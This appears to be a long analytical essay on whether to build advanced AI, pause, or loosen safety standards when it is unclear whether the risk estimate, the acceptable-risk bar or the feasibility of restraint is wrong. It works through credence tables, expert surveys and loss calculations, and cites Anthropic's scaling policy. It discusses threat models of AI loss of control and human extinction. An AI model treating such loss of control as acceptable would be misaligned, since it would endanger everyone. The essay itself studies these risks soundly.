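# Whether to build advanced AI, hold off, or change the safety standard when it is unclear which premise is wrong

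## What is being decided, and which three premises are in doubt?

A safety standard for advanced AI is a rule about what a developer must show before it may build a system. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first version, from September 2023, listed levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

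A promise like that becomes awkward if the models keep improving while the developer remains unable to implement the safeguards for the next level. In February, Anthropic (2026) came close to reporting this about its own policy when it wrote that the protections planned for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

A developer in that position, or a government overseeing one, has three choices. Building means going ahead now without meeting the standard. Holding means not building until someone meets it. Reformulating means replacing the standard with one that developers can meet, and building once they do.

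Applied as written, the old standard requires holding off. The case for building or for changing the standard rests on doubt about the risk estimate, the bar or restraint. The risk estimate is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds the system without meeting the standard. The bar is the level of risk the standard allows or the level of assurance it requires. Restraint means that neither this builder nor anyone else able to build the system does so.

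Decision-makers have to choose before they know which of these doubts, if any, is justified. Decision theorists express this uncertainty as credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. They compare choices by expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, with no loss otherwise, is an expected loss of 10. Irreversible errors, whose main damage no later decision can undo, complicate the choice further. In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky traces most of the danger of advanced AI to such errors. Scientists can usually retry as many times as they need, but if the first attempt to run a system capable of killing everyone fails, nobody will be left to try again.

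### The argument for not building

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk estimate is 10 percent and the bar is 1 percent. The argument then runs:

1. Building the system without meeting the standard carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe (the risk premise).
2. Nobody may build at that risk, since the bar is 1 percent (the bar premise).
3. The system can stay unbuilt, because this builder and all the others are able to hold back (the restraint premise).
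4. Nobody can meet the standard.
5. So nobody should build the system.

The first four claims are consistent because there is a possible situation in which all of them are true. Suppose a single government owns every machine able to train the system. Its scientists put the risk at 10 percent, its legal limit is 1 percent, and no one knows how to reduce the risk. That government can leave the system unbuilt without contradiction.

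The conclusion also follows. If nobody can meet the standard, anyone who builds does so without meeting it and takes a 10 percent risk, which the bar rules out. The argument includes the restraint premise because of an old principle in ethics that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. Someone who grants step 4 and still wants to build must therefore reject at least one of the risk, bar and restraint premises.

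Someone who is very sure that building advanced AI is right may reason backwards and infer that one of the premises must be false. That inference is legitimate if their confidence has some support beyond the appeal of the technology. But it doesn't show which premise to reject, and the advice changes depending on which one is rejected.

### Not yet and never

The question is what to do given that step 4 holds. That step still needs some care, because a standard concerns what a developer can show, and a system might be safe even if nobody can demonstrate it. Anthropic faced this problem when assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that it was high. Failure to meet a standard is some evidence of danger but not proof,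 so the risk premise needs its own defence.

"Cannot" may also mean "not yet" or "never". Westover (2026) argues for "not yet" in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, claiming that at present nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover wants an international ban until a science of building such systems exists. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic, also explicitly does not claim impossibility in principle. He writes in the MIRI essay that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months.

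Under "not yet", a builder who holds is waiting, with benefits lost and harms suffered in the meantime, whereas under "never" the builder gives up the system for good. Nobody deciding today can be certain which it is, and some obstacles don't fit either description neatly. For example, RAND, a research organisation, defines a security level for stopping the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cites this level as currently out of reach and likely to require help from national security agencies. A single company may never reach it alone, but a company working with a government might.

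### What follows if a premise is false

If the risk estimate is too high, the advice is to build, provided that the true risk is below the bar. In the example, correcting the estimate from 10 percent to 5 would not change the advice, because 5 percent is still above the bar. Correcting it to half a percent would mean that the developer had delayed building to demonstrate that the risk was below the bar when it already was.

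If the safety standard is too strict, the advice is to reformulate it. In the pseudonymous forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues for a looser standard because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. Most advocates of holding off propose a shorter delay, but wolajacy claims that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on an "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little danger of a stop lasting for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Much of this disagreement about the standard is therefore about whether holding off can be temporary.

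Loosening the safety standard also doesn't help unless the new standard is loose enough to permit the actual risk. Yudkowsky's standard is already very loose, since he would accept a powerful system that did its job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He still expects builders to miss it, because he thinks disaster is close to certain with present methods.

If restraint is infeasible, the advice is less clear. The system will exist whatever this builder does, and the open questions are who builds it and how. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that the necessary chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. He thinks a joint refusal by the powerful actors would provide more time but would not remove the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped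 worldwide.

Under "plan C", one answer to "who and how", the more careful companies race ahead, build the dangerous system with as much lead as they can get, and use that lead to work on safety before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan of winning the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". As this objection suggests, even if restraint fails and someone will build the system, it does not follow that this developer should. That conclusion also requires that the world be safer with this developer in the race than out of it, and every competitor has a motive to believe that about itself.

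### If every premise is true

A fourth possibility is that all three premises are true: the risk is as high as estimated, the safety standard is right, and everyone is able to hold back. In that case, the conclusion stands, and advanced AI should not be built.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, complains that arguments about restraint sometimes fail to deal directly enough with the basic point that safety work takes time and that humanity is destroyed if there is too little of it. Opponents of restraint can deny that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by significantly restraining AI. To the extent that they accept such scenarios, he writes, their position on them amounts to "our plan is to die". For him, the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible in practice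 and whether its side effects, such as a concentration of power, would be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. These are reasons to doubt a premise, which is different from ignoring the conclusion.

People have often passed over the option of holding off. An older essay by Katja Grace, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes the usual response to the idea of slowing down as "of course not", after which people avoided the topic. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably", and she objected to dismissing the whole range of measures without a decent amount of thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that stopping is the obvious first response to helping build something that might kill everyone, and that anyone who carries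 on needs a very good reason. This puts the burden of proof on the builders, and the structure of the argument supports that as long as its premises look plausible. Someone who doubts the premises can meet the burden only by giving reasons against a particular one.

Anthropic described the fourth possibility in its 2023 post *Core Views on AI Safety*. In one pessimistic scenario, controlling an AI more capable than people is an essentially unsolvable problem, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced systems. *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a forum commentary on an interview, contrasts that passage with the chief executive's later remark that pausing the technology is not possible.

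### Amodei and Lifland on pausing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November 2026. Its main news, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Amodei generally proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. He calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

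Calling restraint "infeasible" rejects the restraint premise. The point about authoritarian states also concerns that premise, because the danger arises only if some builders hold off while others go ahead. The point about benefits concerns a future in which everyone holds off and everyone goes without them. Those lost benefits are a reason to loosen the safety standard. The two points are compatible, but they apply to different futures, so someone can accept one without accepting the other.

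The belief that safe AI is possible is harder to match to a premise. If it means that developers can meet the standard, it denies step 4 and the dilemma never arises. The surrounding text suggests that it is instead a claim about the risk premise. Amodei denies that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and holds that the right choices by builders and governments can make the risks "very small". This is a fair correction to the way the premise is often stated. The risk depends on how AI is built, so the premise has to be about the safest way open to someone who cannot meet the standard. It remains an open question whether that risk is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the optimistic conclusion more than he argues for it.

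In the words in brackets, Anthropic concedes the bar premise in outline, since it accepts that there is some level of danger at which it would not build. This is consistent with "infeasible" if that word refers to restraint by all companies, because Anthropic can stop on its own whenever it likes. Its written policy is narrower than the sentence in the essay, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, warns that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, with the least careful companies setting the pace. Its firm commitments to delay apply when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic also pointed out in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very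 powerful systems exist, so a promise to stop if its beliefs change helps only if they change in time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes the sentence and proposes nearly the reverse. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He keeps the risk premise because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. His bar for building existentially dangerous AI is "high confidence" that people know how to do it safely. He would find out whether restraint is possible by trying it. If the negotiations fail and China's leadership seems set on racing regardless, he would resume development,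 as slowly as possible without losing. He too would then be building before his own bar was met, so his support for step 5 is conditional.

Amodei and Lifland are closer on restraint than their slogans suggest. Both want talks with China on safety, and both have a plan in case the talks fail. They disagree more about how long the wait will last. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that high confidence is only a year or two away, even with AI speeding up the safety research, and he notes that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary.

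## How should belief be divided among the premises?

The risk, bar and restraint premises can each be true or false, which gives eight cases. Anyone deciding whether to build needs a credence in each case, and the eight credences have to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a decision-maker gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true and treats the premises as independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change their credence in the others. The chance that all the premises are true is then the product of their separate chances. The same multiplication gives the chance that particular premises are false and the rest are true, with 0.2 replacing 0.8 for each false premise.

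| Premises that fail | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51.2% |
| Only the risk premise | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 12.8% |
| Only the bar premise | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 12.8% |
| Only the restraint premise | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 12.8% |
| Exactly two (three cases) | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 for each | 9.6% in total |
| All three | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |

Someone who finds every premise fairly convincing should therefore give only 51 percent to all of them being true.

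Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a writer who slightly underestimates each of many probabilities and multiplies them will always get a very small number, and readers may accept it because each moderate figure looks reasonable. The effect is already large with three premises. At 90 percent each, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent. An opponent of holding off who lowers each credence to 80 percent reduces that chance to 51 percent.

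### Errors in both directions

The 49 percent chance that some premise fails is not the chance that building is right, because some errors strengthen the case for holding off. If the true risk in the running example is 30 percent instead of 10, building is even worse than it looked. The 1 percent bar could also be too lax, for instance if the right limit is 0.1 percent, and people disagree on moral grounds about where to set it. An error in the premise about restraint can only weaken the case for holding off, because that premise already says that everyone can hold back.

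Experts can underestimate a danger even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

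Suppose the 20 points of doubt about the risk estimate split into 12 points that the true risk is below the bar and 8 that it is higher than estimated. Suppose also that the 20 points of doubt about the bar split into 12 points that it is so strict that the right bar would permit the risk and 8 that it is too lax. The chance that no error favours building is then 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.8, or 62 percent, instead of 51 percent.

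Doubt about a risk estimate lowers the overall risk only if the possible overestimates outweigh the possible underestimates, which depends on the size of the errors as well as their probability. Suppose a decision-maker has 80 percent credence that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, 12 percent credence that it is half a percent, and 8 percent credence that it is 30 percent. The overall risk is then 8 + 0.06 + 2.4, or about 10.5 percent. That is slightly above the original estimate of 10 percent, even though the decision-maker thinks an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate. For a choice made today, the figure to compare with the bar is the overall one.

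### Flaws in the argument behind an estimate

A risk estimate comes from an argument, and whoever made the argument may have relied on a bad theory, built a bad model or miscalculated. Ord and colleagues write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only that number. Readers have to add the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

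Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 percent, but its argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 20 percent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 percent, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.1 × 20, or 2 percent. The total risk is 2.9 percent, nearly three times the report's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

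The correction can also lower an estimate. If a report puts the risk at 20 percent, with the same 10 percent chance of a flaw and a risk of only 2 percent given a flaw, the corrected estimate is 18 + 0.2, or 18.2 percent. This is a much smaller proportional change. Ord and colleagues designed the correction for tiny probabilities, where it can raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, and they note that it makes little difference to moderate ones.

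This imbalance affects the two sides of the dispute differently. A developer with an argument that its system carries no risk would still miss a bar of 1 percent if the argument had a 10 percent chance of being flawed and the risk given a flaw were above 10 percent. Someone who wants to bring the running estimate of 10 percent down to the bar by doubting the argument behind it must be at least 90 percent sure that the argument is flawed, even if a flaw would mean no risk. Being that sure takes a strong, specific reason to think the estimate is too high, which general remarks about uncertainty don't provide.

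Ord and colleagues use retraction rates as a lower bound on the chance that an argument is flawed, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Their closest parallel to an AI safety case is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the report. The report had relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but no one would be around to observe a world in which they had. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny. Arguments about advanced AI rest on far less settled theory than particle physics, so a 10 percent chance of a flaw is not excessive.

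The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. For the particle colliders, Ord and colleagues wrote that "we really have very little idea" what it should be.

### How far apart experts are

Estimates from people who rely on other arguments could supply that number, but they cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95 percent from Yudkowsky and 46 percent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that the probability is effectively zero. Many such estimates have no deadline, and some concern only extinction while others include a permanent loss of human power.

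Surveys can at least put the same question to everyone. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel, which had 339 experts according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 percent and 1 percent. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance to an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

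*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also used a fairly low threshold. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, in which they read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts gave a mean probability of 21.5 percent that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such an outcome if governments and companies added no new safeguards. This is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 1 percent or less by 2030, because that estimate was for the deaths of some 800 million people, a far larger event than a $100 billion loss.

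Respondents still differ when the wording is almost the same. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked an adapted version before the event began, gave a median between 40 and 60 percent and a mean of 50.5 percent. The gap has several possible causes. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

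Bringing the two sides together may not help much. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, put it at 0.12 percent. Most of this disagreement did not depend on anything the participants could check by 2030.

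None of these surveys measures belief in the risk premise, which concerns what happens if someone builds the system without meeting the standard. A respondent who expects governments to step in first may give a low probability of catastrophe and still think that building the system this way would be very dangerous. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents, for example, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four component probabilities and notes that no one seems to have asked experts for any of them. The surveys are therefore a good reason not to be certain about the risk, but they don't establish how much credence the premise deserves.

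### Links between the premises

If three premises are each 80 percent likely to be true but may not be independent, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. It is 40 percent if at most one of them can be false, and 80 percent if they are either all true or all false.

The premises about risk and restraint are the most likely to be linked, because frightened governments and companies may be more willing to hold back. Suppose restraint has an 85 percent chance of being feasible if the risk is as high as estimated, and a 60 percent chance if it is not. The overall credence in restraint is still 80 percent (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60). But the chance that all three premises are true rises to 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8, or 54 percent, because restraint is now more likely when the risk is as high as estimated.

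This link exists only if the danger is visible in time, since people react to the risk they perceive, not the true risk. Some causes of high risk also make restraint harder, which weakens the link further. Both optimists and pessimists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. Having less time also makes restraint harder to arrange. Competition may have the same two effects. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated it among the most severe risks because racing developers are more likely to release unsafe systems, and such developers are also unlikely to hold back. If restraint has a 75 percent chance of being feasible when the risk is high and is certain to be feasible when the risk is low, the credence in restraint is again 80 percent, but the probability that all three premises are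 true is only 48 percent.

Moderate links between the premises, in either direction, move the result by about three points, much less than adjusting each credence by ten points does. The links matter more to someone who already accepts that the risk is high, because that person should use 85 or 75 percent for restraint, depending on the link's direction, instead of the general 80.

People's beliefs about the premises are also correlated. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that developers should build very capable AI soon. Others expected AI systems to develop drives of their own and wanted to go more slowly. These correlations may come from what people have read, since the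 least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research, or from people choosing a pace first and then adopting beliefs that support it. They don't show that low risk and easy control go together in the world.

### A panel that accepts every premise and rejects the conclusion

Governments and companies often leave such decisions to a committee, and a committee's views can be inconsistent even if each member's are consistent. For example, three members might vote on the argument against building, and each might reject a different premise.

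| | Risk premise | Bar premise | Restraint premise | "Do not build" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Member B | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Member C | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The panel accepts every premise by two votes to one but unanimously rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example with the same structure, in which three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the protection would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three workers vote against the purchase.

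A better voting rule won't remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) restate their proof that no procedure can meet three reasonable conditions and always give the group complete and consistent views. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, based only on the members' views on that proposition.

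The panel must therefore give something up. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects "do not build" but has no agreed alternative, because A thinks the system is safe enough, B wants a looser standard and C expects someone else to build it anyway. If it votes on the premises and accepts what follows from them, it will hold off, which no member wants. Pettit describes another option, keeping the vote on the conclusion and overruling the majority on one premise. But from the votes alone, this panel has no reason to overrule one premise rather than another.

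Credences partly avoid the problem, since List and Pettit's theorem is about all-or-nothing judgments. If the three members are certain of their views, each gives zero credence to the case in which all three premises are true. Averaging their credences case by case keeps that credence at zero and gives one third to each case in which a single premise is false. Averaging premise by premise gives each premise two thirds, and multiplying those averages gives a 30 percent chance that all three are true, although every member thinks the chance is zero. A panel should therefore ask its members for credences in the eight combinations of true and false premises, not only in the three premises.

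### Reasoning backwards from "we should build"

All three members of that panel might be more confident that building is right than they are in their reasons for it. With the credences in the first table, the probability that all three premises are true is 51.2 percent. Building is wrong if they are all true, so someone with those credences cannot consistently be more than 48.8 percent confident that building is right. A person who is 90 percent confident has to lower either that confidence or their belief in the premises. Either change can make their beliefs consistent, so the choice should depend on which belief has better evidence.

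Suppose the evidence for building is strong enough to rule out the possibility that no premise fails. Scaling the remaining credences up to 100 percent raises each premise's probability of being false from 20 percent to 41 percent. Each is still more likely true than not, so the evidence doesn't justify concluding that the risk must be low. Unequal credences make the inference more informative. If the risk and bar premises each start with a 90 percent probability of being true and restraint starts with 60, restraint is then 78 percent likely to be false, compared with 19 percent for each of the others.

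Reasoning backwards is legitimate only if confidence in building has independent support, such as a sign that the argument against building would also forbid clearly safe acts. Ord and colleagues considered this objection to their own work. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, and if their reasoning forbade dropping pencils, something would be wrong with it. They replied that their reasoning does not forbid this, because without any plausible mechanism, disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping the pencil. Researchers have proposed mechanisms by which advanced AI could cause disaster, so builders cannot give that reply.

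A record of failed predictions would be better evidence, and it would also suggest which premise is wrong. Suppose a method of estimating risk had given each of the last twenty systems a 10 percent chance of causing a major accident, and none had caused one. If the method's estimates were right, there was only a 12 percent chance of that happening. This test works less well for extinction than for accidents that leave observers behind, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about the collider.

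The inference is motivated when confidence in building advanced AI comes from wanting the result. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one. In risk assessment, they expect it from advocates who want to find safety and from protesters who want to find danger. A subtler mistake is to count the same reason twice. The benefits of advanced AI are a reason to loosen the safety standard, but someone who has already counted them there cannot use them again as independent evidence that the risk is low or that restraint is impossible.

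Another warning sign is doubt that shifts from one premise to another when the first is defended. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while their companies continued to build. If the bar is 1 percent, anyone who holds such a figure has conceded the risk premise and has to defend building by rejecting either the bar or restraint, which is not dishonest. But if they then answered a good defence of restraint by deciding that the risk was small after all, we could reasonably suspect that they had started from the conclusion. One safeguard is to write down credences in the premises before working out what they imply. Ord and colleagues suggest another, in which one team tries to estimate the risk objectively, a second tries to demonstrate a danger, and the two repeatedly criticise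 each other's work.

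## What does each choice lose if it turns out to be wrong?

Whether to build depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely each premise is to be true, because some mistakes are far worse than others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what governments could lose by deciding wrongly on a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If they refuse to sign and carry on building, they risk human extinction. If they halt, they risk missing out on the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits of the most advanced AI, and falling behind any nation that doesn't sign or doesn't comply.

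Comparing such different losses requires a common scale. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. A delay that seems exactly as bad as a 3 percent chance of catastrophe then counts as a loss of 3. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, chosen to show which assumptions matter. Anyone who disagrees with a number can substitute another and recalculate.

### The loss table

From here on, the risk estimate is 20 percent and the bar is 2 percent, instead of 10 and 1. The other assumptions are:

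- If the risk estimate is too high, the true risk of building now is 2 percent.
- Holding until someone meets the standard leaves a risk of 2 percent.
- The delay cost of holding is 3, or 30 if the bar is too strict.
- Reformulating cuts a 20 percent risk to 10 percent and has a third of the delay cost of holding.
- If restraint is infeasible, a rival builds the system at a risk of 25 percent. A builder who reformulates must then keep pace with the rival and gains no safety.

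Each entry in the table is the risk of catastrophe plus any delay cost.

| | Building | Holding | Reformulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No premise fails | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| Risk estimate too high | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Bar too strict | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Restraint infeasible | 20 | 25 | 20 |

If no premise fails, building loses 20. Holding loses 5, with 3 for the delay and 2 for the remaining risk. Reformulating loses 11, with 10 for the remaining risk and 1 for the shorter delay.

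If the risk estimate is too high, building loses 2. Holding off loses 5, of which 3 comes from the delay and 2 from the risk, which stays at 2 percent. Changing the safety standard loses 1 from the delay and 2 from the risk. Holding off is a mistake in this case, but it loses only 3 more than building. Building when no premise fails loses 15 more than holding off.

Some advocates of a slowdown would find the risk figures far too low. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, a proposal called Plan A. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo said AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Even under Plan A, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

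If the risk were 50 percent now and 15 percent after the wait, building would lose 50 and holding off would lose 18, a gap of 32 instead of 15. The comparison depends on how much risk the wait removes, so a pessimist who doubts that waiting ever makes AI safe can still have a stronger reason to wait than the example gives.

### What a delay costs

Waiting until the standard is met lowers the risk from 20 percent to 2, which is worth 18 on the scale. That makes waiting worthwhile if the delay loses 3. If the delay loses 30, the standard is too strict, because the delay loses more than the added safety is worth. In that case, building loses 20, while holding off loses 32, with 30 from the delay and 2 from the remaining risk. Reformulating the standard loses 10 from the risk and 10 from the delay, so it does no better than building.

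The two losses from delay imply very different limits on acceptable risk. Someone who expects to lose 5 by holding off should prefer to build now if the risk is below 5 percent, but for someone who expects to lose 32, the limit is 32 percent.

Economic models give limits almost as far apart. In slides on AI and growth, Charles Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time chance of AI killing everyone people should accept in return for faster growth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the limit is 33 percent. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that as people get richer, the limit is 2 percent or less. But if AI also halves death rates, the limit in the second case rises to 25 percent, because people care about their total risk of dying, regardless of whether cancer or AI kills them.

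These limits don't directly measure what would be lost by delaying. Jones compares developing AI with never developing it, but a builder who holds off expects to get the benefits later and loses only what is missed by waiting. Economies also grow without advanced AI. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post, adds this growth and the option of a pause to Jones's model. It finds that the growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

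A delay cost of 3 is already substantial. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. At that rate, this delay cost is equivalent to each person losing about $300,000. The delay would have to be long, or the benefits of advanced AI very large, to cause a loss of that size.

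Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest reasons for the higher figure. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His models use a person-affecting view, in which what happens to particular people matters but bringing future generations into existence has no weight. On this view, people would mostly lose the rest of lives that would have ended anyway if humanity went extinct, while many would lose the chance of a cure if development were delayed.

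*The Economics of p(doom)*, by contrast, finds in its main results that a planner acting for humanity may refuse to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction cannot be cut to zero. This result reverses only if well-being at any one time can grow without limit. Disagreement about how much would be lost by delaying is therefore partly about ethics and partly about how far great wealth can improve well-being, and more research on AI safety would not resolve either question.

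Besides losing benefits, delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might help to prevent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these dangers, and predicts that their combined risk will rise during a long delay while the risk from AI falls. The essay also lists the collapse of an international deal and the progress of hidden projects. These two belong under the failure of restraint in the loss table, and including them under delay as well would count them twice.

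The table leaves out anything a builder might learn while waiting, which would reduce the losses from holding.

### When a rival builds the system

If restraint is infeasible, a builder that holds off loses nothing from delay, because a rival builds the system anyway. Its loss is the rival's 25 percent risk of a catastrophe, which would harm it as much as one caused by its own system. The race model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same assumption, treating loss of control over a superintelligence as a "public cost" that threatens both the developer and its rival.

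That model also assumes that safety checks and gradual release reduce risk but slow progress. A builder who has to keep up with a rival cannot accept the delay, so reformulating loses 20, the same as building. This is a pessimistic assumption, and a builder with a long lead could do better.

The rival's 25 percent is the easiest number in the table to dispute. It assumes that the builder that holds off is the safer of the two, which companies have an interest in believing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes Sam Altman as justifying OpenAI's releases partly by arguing that only democratic AI led by the United States can guard against authoritarian alternatives. If the rival would be just as careful, holding off loses 20 and is no worse than building.

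A failed attempt at restraint might also make the race more dangerous. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that anyone who broke the deal could use these chips. If the deal collapsed in 2033, AI systems could improve themselves about 25 times faster than if there had been no deal. Forethought thinks this matters little if catastrophe is already 99 percent likely, but a lot if it is 10 percent likely. In the example, where catastrophe is 20 percent likely, an increase of five percentage points is modest.

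The table also treats restraint as all or nothing, although in practice some rivals may hold back while others build.

### How likely must it be that no premise fails?

Subtracting the losses from holding from the losses from building gives the advantage of holding in each case. It is 15 if no premise fails, −3 if the risk estimate is too high, −12 if the bar is too strict and −5 if restraint is infeasible. Weighting these by credence gives a rule for choosing between the two. Hold if

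15 × P(none fails) > 3 × P(risk estimate too high) + 12 × P(bar too strict) + 5 × P(restraint infeasible)

where P stands for the credence in each case.

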